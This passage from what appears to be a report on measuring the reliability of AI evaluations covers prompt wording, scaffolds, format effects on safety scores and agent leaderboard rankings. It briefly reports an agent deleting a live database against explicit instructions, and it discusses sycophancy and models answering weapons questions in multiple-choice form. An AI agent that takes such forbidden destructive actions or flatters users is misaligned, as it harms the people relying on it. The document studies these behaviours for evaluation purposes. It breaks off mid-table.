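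Messing sets a stricter standard, which also requires the answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same. Some of Raj and colleagues' changes to coding tasks would not meet it. Their irrelevant insertions can include a time limit, and an agent that hurries in response has understood its instructions correctly.

An evaluator can check that wordings are equivalent by showing each one to someone who has not seen the others and asking what a correct result must contain. For a τ-bench task, the answer would be the final state of the database. If the answers differ, the wordings are not equivalent. The evaluator should do this check before running the agent, because an evaluator who has seen the scores may be tempted to reject the wordings that lowered them, which would remove the effect under study.

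### Why estimates of prompt sensitivity disagree

In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Two studies from 2026 found much smaller effects, but they seem to contradict each other.

Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, with four wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. The terms involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, or 6.1% under a statistical model better suited to right-or-wrong answers.

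A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Crude answer matching may have inflated some earlier estimates of prompt sensitivity in the same way.

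Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in performance for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to changes that preserve meaning. On MMLU, the share was over half.

One reason for the difference is that their changes were harsher. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy within each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

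| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and other word-level edits | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

Paraphrasing the instructions hardly affected Claude's scores. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, had a much larger drop. These drops are for the worst change of each type, so they somewhat overstate the effect of a typical change. The lowest of several noisy scores is also likely to be low partly by chance.

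The second reason is run noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so the share they attribute to wording includes run noise, and they call it an upper bound. Nobody knows how far it is above the true value, but the gap may be small for Claude, which ran at temperature 0 and usually had to give only a letter.

Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, while Messing splits the variance of an average over many answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, so its single answers have a variance of 0.16. The middle column of the table divides this variance into three parts of invented size. The last column shows what remains of each part after averaging over 200 questions, four wordings and eight runs.

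| Source | Variance of a single answer | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.08 | 0.000400 |
| Questions × wordings | 0.02 | 0.000025 |
| Runs | 0.06 | 0.000009 |

With one run per wording, Romanou and colleagues' method would combine the last two rows and attribute 50% of the variance to wording. Messing's method would attribute about 6% to it. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, so the two published figures may conflict much less than they appear to.

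Messing's result is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who needs a reliable average over many questions, provided that every wording asks for an answer in the same format. Romanou and colleagues' findings are more relevant to someone who depends on the answer to one carelessly typed question. Neither study tested agents, but Princeton's tests did, and casual paraphrases lowered the GAIA scores of two of the newest models by about 10 points.

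### Rewording tests of misconduct

Evaluators also stage scenarios to see whether an agent will deceive someone or break a rule, and the rate of misconduct may depend on the phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues discuss Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They suggest that a paraphrase test would show whether an agent still obeys such a prohibition when the wording changes. Their own prompt robustness score doesn't test this because it measures accuracy.

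In these scenarios, it is harder to judge whether two wordings are equivalent. "Never delete the database" and "try not to delete the database" refer to the same action, but the second leaves room for exceptions. Each wording has to keep the same prohibition, the same reason to break it and the same apparent chance of getting caught. Otherwise, a change in the rate of misconduct may be a sensible response to a different situation.

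A ratio like Princeton's would also be a poor measure of rare misconduct. If a new wording tripled the misconduct rate from 1% to 3%, the share of runs without misconduct would fall only from 99% to 97%, for a score of 0.98. It would be better to compare the misconduct rates directly, but an evaluator would need about 765 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level.

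## One safety question in two formats: a pre-registered study

Princeton's paraphrases changed the wording of a question but kept the form of the answer. Switching the same question between multiple-choice and open-ended formats can change a safety score more than most paraphrases do. Gringras (2026) found this effect in *Safety Under Scaffolding* while testing whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a scaffold. Gringras first published the study in March 2026 and revised it in October.

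Six models answered 2,617 items from four sources:

- BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias. Many of its questions give too little information to single out a person, so the right answer is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA (817 items) asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test (500 items) describes a user with strong views and then asks for an opinion. The model passes if it does not simply side with the user.
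- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 items together) test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming.

The first three are multiple choice, and a program compares the chosen letter with a key. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges the fourth.

Each model answered every item directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews a draft answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts. Gringras excluded 2,696 faulty records, most of them answers to sycophancy items from the wrong Gemini model, and analysed 60,112 answers. Each model answered each item only once per set-up, so the study cannot measure how much answers vary between repeated runs.

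### Methods from clinical trials

Gringras, who comes from medicine, borrowed three practices from clinical research. The first is pre-registration, which means publicly filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so that failed predictions stay visible. Gringras predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. He correctly predicted that the critic would reduce sycophancy, but his other three predictions about particular benchmarks failed.

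Pre-registration also shows where the plan changed. The original "sycophancy" items turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them and kept the old ones as a control. The format experiment came later still, and the paper labels it exploratory, although its design was final before data collection.

The second practice is blinding. Before the judge sees an answer, a program removes signs of which model and scaffold produced it. This matters only for the 19% of answers that a language model judges. A program scores the rest by comparing letters, so signs of an answer's source can't bias the score.

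The third is equivalence testing. A difference may be non-significant only because there is too little data. With 500 items per condition and a pass rate of 90%, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 points, so it could easily miss a drop of 3. In an equivalence test, the evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. Gringras chose 2 points. The overall effect of ReAct was −0.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to −0.3, which is significantly different from zero but too small to matter by the registered standard.

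The critic's overall effect was also −0.8 points and passed the same test, but the results for each benchmark look very different.

| Change from direct access, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All answers | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

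The critic counts as equivalent to direct access overall only because a large loss on BBQ cancels gains elsewhere. Just four of the 12 benchmark results pass the equivalence test individually.

The critic's instructions may explain its lower scores on BBQ. In a follow-up, Gringras put 300 BBQ questions through chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions changed scores by at most 3.4 points, while instructions to search hard for bias lowered them in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. With the instructions to search for bias, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions that the text settled.

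### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce lowered the overall safety rate from 75.9% to 68.6%, which is about one extra failure for every 14 questions. A BBQ question might have the options "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret".

1. The model reads the whole question and writes several sub-questions, for example one about what the text says.
2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, answer one sub-question each. They see nothing else. In a sample of traces, at most 4% of worker prompts contained the answer options.
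3. A final call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and picks a letter.

A worker that isn't told "Not answerable" is allowed may name a person, and that name is then passed to the final call. DeepSeek V3.2 gave biased answers to 2.7% of the ambiguous BBQ questions with direct access and to 28.9% under map-reduce. On TruthfulQA, the workers have to recall a fact instead of only recognising it.

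Two further tests support this explanation. A different map-reduce program, whose workers also see the original question, lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points for the study's own version on the same questions. Gringras also gave the options to every worker, which recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, depending on the model, according to a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. This second test cannot show how much of the overall 7.3-point loss came from the missing options, because the repaired prompt also told workers to consider the options and the test covered only BBQ and TruthfulQA.

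The loss affects anyone who puts multiple-choice questions through this scaffold. But few customers ask questions in that form, so the loss is weak evidence about how safe a map-reduce product would be.

### The same items as open questions

The missing options left it unclear how much the format matters by itself, so Gringras gave five models each of 220 items in both formats, once directly and once through a scaffold that passed the full question to every call. The last two rows of the table, facts about AI and the general-knowledge test MMLU, are comparisons that do not measure safety.

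| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open question | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models looked about 5 to 20 points safer when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list of options. But they scored 9 points lower in their own words on MMLU, a knowledge test whose options always include the right answer.

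Gringras cautions that the two formats also differed in scoring. A program checked the letters, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers under separate instructions for each benchmark. The gaps therefore reflect the whole procedure, and a lenient judge may account for an unknown part of them. The control on AI facts cannot rule this out. It has only ten items, and its scores in the two formats differ by one point, 77 versus 76 correct answers out of 100. The drop on MMLU shows that the judge was not lenient on every benchmark, but it could still have been lenient under the instructions for a particular safety test. A better check would be to have people rescore the answers without knowing their source.

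The multiple-choice scores are also open to doubt. The blog post reports a BBQ gap of 16.2 points, while the revised paper reports 4.8. The open-question score is 99.2% in both, so only the multiple-choice score changed. The rule for extracting the answer letter from a response can change scores by this much. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and taking the last valid letter raised its accuracy on one BBQ set from 76.7% to 93.0%.

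The format affected models differently, so no fixed correction would convert scores from one format to the other. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher on open questions than on multiple choice, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher. The top-ranked model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on multiple choice to Opus on open questions.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the format changes a model's behaviour and not just its score. The researchers gave two small models questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The models almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions that they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. Here too the scoring differed between formats, but the researchers also ran an experiment within the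 multiple-choice format. When they disabled ten of the components that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a letter, the probability that its reply would begin like a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random components had almost no effect. The result was weaker in the second model. A multiple-choice score on such a test mainly measures what a model knows, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model would help an attacker needs open questions.

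### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy result hardly changed. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
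| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The two large changes are too big to be explained by chance, since each would have a standard error of about 3 points or less even if the direct and map-reduce answers were independent. Opus led Llama 4 by 38 points with direct access but by only 2.4 under map-reduce. A company using Opus would be badly wrong to conclude from the bottom row alone that the scaffold was harmless.

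The sub-questions offer a possible explanation. Opus wrote sub-questions that repeated the user's politics, values or opinions on about half of the items. It resisted only 18.7% of the time on those items, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4 repeated such details on only a quarter of the items. Gringras treats this as exploratory, because a model may repeat a user's politics on the same items where it would have agreed with the user anyway.

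### A scorer that looks for keywords

Many evaluators detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". An earlier version of the paper did this too, although the registered plan specified a language-model judge. The revision used the judge as planned and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. With keyword searches, four of the five would have been false, reversed or overstated.

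DeepSeek's safety on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under a scaffold according to the keyword scorer, but rose by 3.6 according to the judge. The keyword scorer also flagged 39.3% of the sub-questions inside scaffolds as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. The keyword scorer erred partly because it counted long refusals with explanations as partial compliance. The only finding that held fully under both methods was that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, by 15.3 points on one and 13.7 on the other.

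A keyword scorer always gives the same response the same score, but its chance-corrected agreement with the judge across 11,622 responses was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with a second judge, Opus 4.6, was 0.86.

### Can one number summarise a model's safety?

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single safety score would be if it averaged all four benchmarks and all four set-ups. With models as the object of measurement, the generalizability coefficient, G, is 0.251. The estimated variance between models is 0.00069 (a standard deviation of 2.6 points), which implies an error variance of about 0.0021 (a standard deviation of 4.5 points). At face value, three-quarters of the variance in the combined score comes from the choice of tests, mostly because different models do well on different benchmarks. A model that leads on these four could easily trail on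 another four. The models are still not equally safe, since they differ by 38 points on sycophancy alone.

A decision study projects that G would rise to only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups. If nearly all the error comes from the benchmarks, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. It is this wide mainly because the calculation includes only five models, as Gemini had no valid sycophancy scores. The variance of the five combined scores is about 0.0027, the sum of the two parts above. With five values from a normal distribution, the true variance could plausibly be 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, or 0.001 to 0.023. Subtracting an error variance of 0.0021 leaves between 0 and 0.021, so G could be between 0 and 0.91. A sixth model would lower the top of that range only to 0.88.

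The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. G is 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and 0.00 on the data before the exclusions. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on a single safety score from these benchmarks. The evidence supports that advice but does not show that such a score is worthless.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

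Suppose that a test procedure shifts every score by b points from what the evaluator wants to measure, and that run noise has a standard deviation of s. The typical error of an average over K runs is

√(b² + s²/K)

If b is 5 points and s is 1.5, the error is 5.2 points after one run and 5.0 after ten. The standard error that the evaluator calculates from the runs falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the result looks three times as precise but is hardly any closer to the target.

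Changing the procedure can reveal such a shift. The blog post describes a 2024 exercise in which government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models tied when the scaffold handled everything automatically, but their scores spread out when they had to do the work themselves.

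Some scoring errors show up only when someone reads the answers. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two products on the questions about AI facts. The scoring program had accepted any single capital letter as an answer, so when a response began "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as option I. Restricting the program to valid letters reduced the gap to 15 points.

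## Agent leaderboards: which rankings would survive a repeat

Most agent leaderboards rank combinations of a model and a scaffold, but readers often treat them as rankings of models. Repeating the evaluation with other scaffolds might change the order of the models, even if every listed combination would score the same again. Hardy and colleagues used existing leaderboard data to estimate how reliable each kind of ranking is.

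Hardy and colleagues took most of their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues set up to run many agents under common conditions (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They used 29,923 HAL runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. They added 13 small benchmarks from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi, Lin and colleagues selected from existing tests (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 2026), for a total of 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks.

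The HAL data have large gaps. Only nine models ran on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one.

### A model for pass/fail results

Pass rates near 0% or 100% have little room to vary, which distorts an ordinary variance calculation. Hardy and colleagues therefore work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a run passes. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to chances of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. For each benchmark, they treat the log-odds as a sum:

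log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + (model × scaffold)

The model × scaffold effect, for example, is how much better or worse a model does in one scaffold than its own average and the scaffold's average would predict. Each effect has its own variance across the benchmark. Each run passes with probability p. This is equivalent to adding a random number with a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.29) to the log-odds of p and recording a pass if the total is above zero.

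With I tasks and A scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(models × tasks)/I + σ²(models × scaffolds)/A + σ²(remainder)/(I × A)]

The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The second term in the denominator is variance from how well particular models happen to suit the chosen tasks, and using more tasks reduces it. The third is variance from how well they happen to suit the chosen scaffolds, and only using more scaffolds reduces it. The rest is variance specific to a single run of one model in one scaffold on one task.

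### One benchmark, two rankings

The HAL data for GAIA, a test of general assistants, cover 165 tasks and two scaffolds. The table shows the estimated share of variance from each source and how much of that variance remains in a score averaged over all tasks in one scaffold.

| Source | Share in a single run | Left in the average | When ranking models | When ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
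| Models | 0.042 | 0.0420 | Signal | Signal |
| Scaffolds | 0.194 | 0.1940 | Cancels | Signal |
| Models × scaffolds | 0.079 | 0.0790 | Error | Signal |
| Tasks | 0.280 | 0.0017 | Cancels | Cancels |
| Models × tasks | 0.102 | 0.0006 | Error | Error |
| Scaffolds × tasks | 0.036 | 0.0002 | Cancels | Error |
| Remainder | 0.267 | 0.0016 | Error | Error |

The reliability of a ranking of models is 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.079 + 0.0006 + 0.0016), or 0.34. Almost all the error comes from the interaction between models and scaffolds (0.079).

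A system here is a fixed combination of model and scaffold. When a leaderboard ranks systems rather than models, the variance of 0.079 from the fit between model and scaffold counts as signal instead of error. The scaffold's own effect, which cancels when all the models use the same scaffold, also counts as signal. The signal variance rises to 0.315 and the error variance is only 0.0024, so the reliability is 0.99. The published median reliabilities are 0.318 for models and 0.990 for systems.

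The other benchmarks follow the same pattern to different degrees.

| Benchmark | Models | Combinations run | Reliability for models | With unlimited tasks | Reliability for systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
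| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. The gain is limited because adding tasks doesn't average out the interaction between models and scaffolds, just as adding items doesn't average out a judge's leniency.

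The published coefficients for models apply to rankings that use one scaffold. Averaging each model over two scaffolds would raise GAIA's coefficient from 0.34 to about 0.51, and reaching 0.8 would take nine. This projection assumes that scaffolds are random draws from a larger population, but most benchmarks in HAL pair a general-purpose scaffold with one or two built for that benchmark, and the specialised ones usually score higher. A buyer who plans to run each model in its best available scaffold would not average over the weaker ones, and would count most of the interaction between model and scaffold as signal.

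### Would another scaffold give the same order?

Inter-scaffold reliability is the expected correlation between models' scores in two scaffolds on the same tasks. Hardy and colleagues' estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing results from scientific papers. If scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order in both scaffolds about 55% of the time on Online Mind2Web and 82% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard.

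This range is almost the same as the range for model rankings because the two formulas are almost the same. With one scaffold, the only difference is that inter-scaffold reliability counts the models × tasks term as signal, since both scaffolds are run on the same tasks. On GAIA that term is 0.0006. The low inter-scaffold figures are therefore not further evidence that model rankings have low reliability.

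Kapoor and colleagues report that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of the two would have favoured one company's models. But the estimate of 0.151 for how much scaffolds matter in general is very imprecise because it comes from only two scaffolds. Its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

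Shi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in its developer's own scaffold and in a common one, Terminus-2. The range of average effects was 5.2 times as large for models as for scaffolds. However, a scaffold's average effect does not change how models rank, and a scaffold that helps half the models and hurts the rest may have no average effect yet reorder them completely.

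Whether a ranking repeats also depends on which models are compared, because large differences between models are easier to reproduce. Shi and colleagues' eight models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. They later ran nine models on the 82 Harbor-Index tasks, again in two scaffolds each, and the top five came in the same order both times. GPT-5.5 led with 28.0% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 19.5% in Terminus-2. This order could still change in a repeat, because each combination of model and scaffold ran only once and the top three models in Terminus-2 passed only 16, 13 and 9 tasks.

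### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

A ranking can show which model is the best agent in general only if it would also hold on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues fitted a second statistical model to all nine HAL benchmarks together and added interactions with the benchmark. The table applies that model's estimates to 1,000 tasks, either all from one benchmark or divided among nine, with one scaffold throughout.

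| Source | Variance | Left with one benchmark | Left with nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (signal) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Models × benchmarks | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Models × scaffolds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Models × benchmarks × scaffolds | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Models × tasks, and remainder | 4.06 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The reliability rises from 0.46 to 0.76 with no extra runs. The published figures, which allow for uncertainty in the variances, are 0.44 and 0.75. With nine benchmarks, the models × scaffolds term is the largest remaining source of error. Using two scaffolds on half as many tasks would raise the reliability to about 0.84 with the same number of runs, by the same formula. This comparison leaves out the work of building or adapting another scaffold.

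The full set of HAL evaluations cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71. They also project that an evenly divided design costing about $19,000 would be roughly as reliable as the full set.

One check of ranking stability used 500 random subsets of tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the subset rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same in only 83% of draws. With 30 tasks, the figures were 0.98 and 99%. A real repeat would agree less well, because the subsets reused runs from the full ranking and so shared their lucky and unlucky results.

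A better test is whether the pooled estimates predict results on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared them with scores on four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of each model's HAL scores. The pooled estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with HAL, and all four 95% intervals for the improvement included zero.

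Some benchmarks are also more useful in a pool than others. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench Hard separated the models most clearly.

### How far the estimates depend on the method

The results on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, cover 14 pairings of 13 models with two scaffolds, so only one model ran with both. Data from one model aren't enough to determine whether scaffolds change the order of models. The published 0.375 therefore depends heavily on the prior, the Bayesian analysis's starting assumption about which variances are plausible.

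Hardy and colleagues also report variance components from other statistical methods. Putting these into the reliability formula shows how much the choice matters:

| Benchmark | Bayesian, log-odds | Standard, log-odds | Bayesian, pass rates | Standard, pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SciCode | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| USACO | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

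GAIA's estimate changes little, and 13 of its 21 models ran in both scaffolds. USACO's estimate is extremely uncertain. SciCode looks reliable on the log-odds scale but not on the scale leaderboards report. Every model passed fewer than 10% of SciCode's 65 tasks, and when pass rates are near zero, a difference of one or two tasks is a large difference in log-odds.

SWE-bench Verified Mini has a gap similar to USACO's, with only two of 24 models listed under both scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues compared 12 models under both, so the dataset may be missing runs or list the same model under different names. Either problem would make the interaction harder to estimate.

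The problem is worse when absolute scores matter, as when a model must reach a pass mark before release. The scaffold's effect then counts as error, and it is estimated from only two scaffolds. On GAIA, the published variance components for pass rates give a reliability of 0.04 with the Bayesian method and 0.22 with the standard one. The Bayesian method's prior on each standard deviation has a scale of 2.5, which is very wide for scores between 0 and 1 and probably inflates the estimated scaffold variance. Both reliabilities are too low to support a pass mark, but the true value is unclear.

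High reliability for systems can also partly reflect an unfair advantage. Kapoor and colleagues found that one τ-bench scaffold contained examples from the test itself, and dropped it from their analysis. Hardy and colleagues still list that scaffold among their three for τ-bench. Any points it gained from the leaked examples would count as signal in the 0.944 reliability for systems, because it would gain them again on every repeat.

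### What repeated runs would have added

Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. When a combination fails unexpectedly, one run is not enough to tell whether the cause is a lasting three-way interaction between model, scaffold and task or only run noise, so the remaining variance includes both.

With K runs of each combination on each task, the remainder splits into

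σ²(models × scaffolds × tasks)/(I × A) + σ²(runs)/(I × A × K)

More runs reduce only the run noise in the remainder. For GAIA, even if the whole remainder were run noise and unlimited runs removed it, the reliability for models would rise only from 0.341 to 0.345, because averaging over 165 tasks has already made the remainder small.

Repeating the whole evaluation on different days could matter much more. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, and that some scaffolds turned rate-limit errors into wrong answers. If such a fault affects one system during its only evaluation, many of its scores fall together. The analysis then counts the drop as a poor fit between model and scaffold, the largest source of error in GAIA's model ranking.

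The same fault would count as signal in the ranking of systems. The coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994 therefore predict how well the order of systems would hold on new tasks of the same kind if nothing else about the evaluation changed. They are not test-retest coefficients, since hardly any system was run on the same test twice.

Shi and colleagues ran each of 16 systems three times on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The roughly 300,000 runs cost more than $300,000 in computing. Their data could be used to separate run noise from the three-way interaction. They could also be used to distinguish a lasting mismatch between model and scaffold from a temporary problem on a single day, but only if the three runs took place on different days.

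## How to design and report a reliability study

Researchers have published several proposals for reporting how reliable a score is, and each covers different sources of variance. Miller (2024) recommended reporting a standard error with every score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out its approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; report AI 800-3). Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made recommendations specifically for agents, as did the KTH researchers who ran coding agents ten times. Weng and colleagues proposed a "Judge Card" for the language models that grade agents.

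| Proposal | What evaluators should report | What it leaves out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Standard errors that allow for related questions; paired differences | Judges and wordings | Almost none |
| Keller and colleagues | Which kind of accuracy the score estimates, and the assumptions behind its interval | Separate terms for judges and wordings | Several trials per question and a statistical model |
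| KTH researchers | Pass@1 averaged over several runs, pass@k, pass^k and a power calculation | Task noise, judges and wordings | Up to 36 sweeps per agent to detect a 1-point gap |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety beside accuracy | A correction for run noise in the robustness ratios | Repeated runs, five paraphrases per task and simulated faults |
| Weng and colleagues | How a judge reacts to rewordings of its policy, and how the evaluator configured it | The agent's own variation; differences between judges | Eight judge calls per item, but no new runs |

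The right error bar depends on whether a study reports benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, two quantities that NIST distinguishes. Evaluators usually divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

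NIST fitted such statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, the language models averaged about 83%. They were more consistent on repeated attempts at a question about a table of penguins than at a question about logical fallacies, but their success varied more across the penguin questions. An evaluator with extra budget should therefore add questions to the penguin test and repeat the existing questions in the logical fallacies test.

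A Judge Card reports how often a judge's verdict changes when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning, whether the verdict moves in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient, and how many of the changes occur in clear-cut cases. It also gives the judge's version, the number of reruns, the rule for extracting a verdict and the date of the audit. Each item needs three identical reruns and five rewordings, so auditing one judge on 200 items takes 1,600 calls.

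Weng and colleagues combine the results into a score from 0 to 1, and judges scored from 0.03 to 0.70. The separate rates are more useful because part of the score depends on the share of changed verdicts that concern clear-cut cases. A judge that changed only one verdict in 200 would get the worst possible mark on that part if that case was clear-cut.

The rate at which a judge's verdicts change between identical reruns also gives a variance component. If two pass/fail verdicts on the same run differ with probability d, the judge's repeat variance is d/2, so GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 6.8% corresponds to a variance of 0.034. Ordinary agent runs would probably give a lower variance, because half of Weng and colleagues' 300 items from one benchmark were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark.

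Current practice falls well short of these proposals. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions, although AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish intervals that account for the sampling of items. NIST is drafting general guidance on running benchmarks. Its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

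Developers have started to give similar advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration.

### A worked example

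Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent breaks an explicit rule when doing so would help it finish a task. Judges grade each run 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise, and the agent misbehaves in about 15% of runs. A single grade has a variance of about 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.128. The invented components below add up to that variance. Each wording is a template that the evaluator applies to every scenario, and every judge uses the same instructions.

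With I scenarios, V wordings, K runs of each wording and M judges who grade every run once, the variance of the average is

σ²(scenarios)/I + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(scenarios × wordings)/(I × V) + σ²(runs)/(I × V × K) + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(scenarios × judges)/(I × M) + σ²(judge repeats)/(I × V × K × M)

The third column of the table applies this to 40 scenarios with one wording, one run and one judge. The last column applies it to 40 scenarios with three wordings, four runs of each and three judges.

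| Source | Variance of one grade | Left with one of each | Left in the larger design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.0400 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Wordings | 0.0004 | 0.00040 | 0.00013 |
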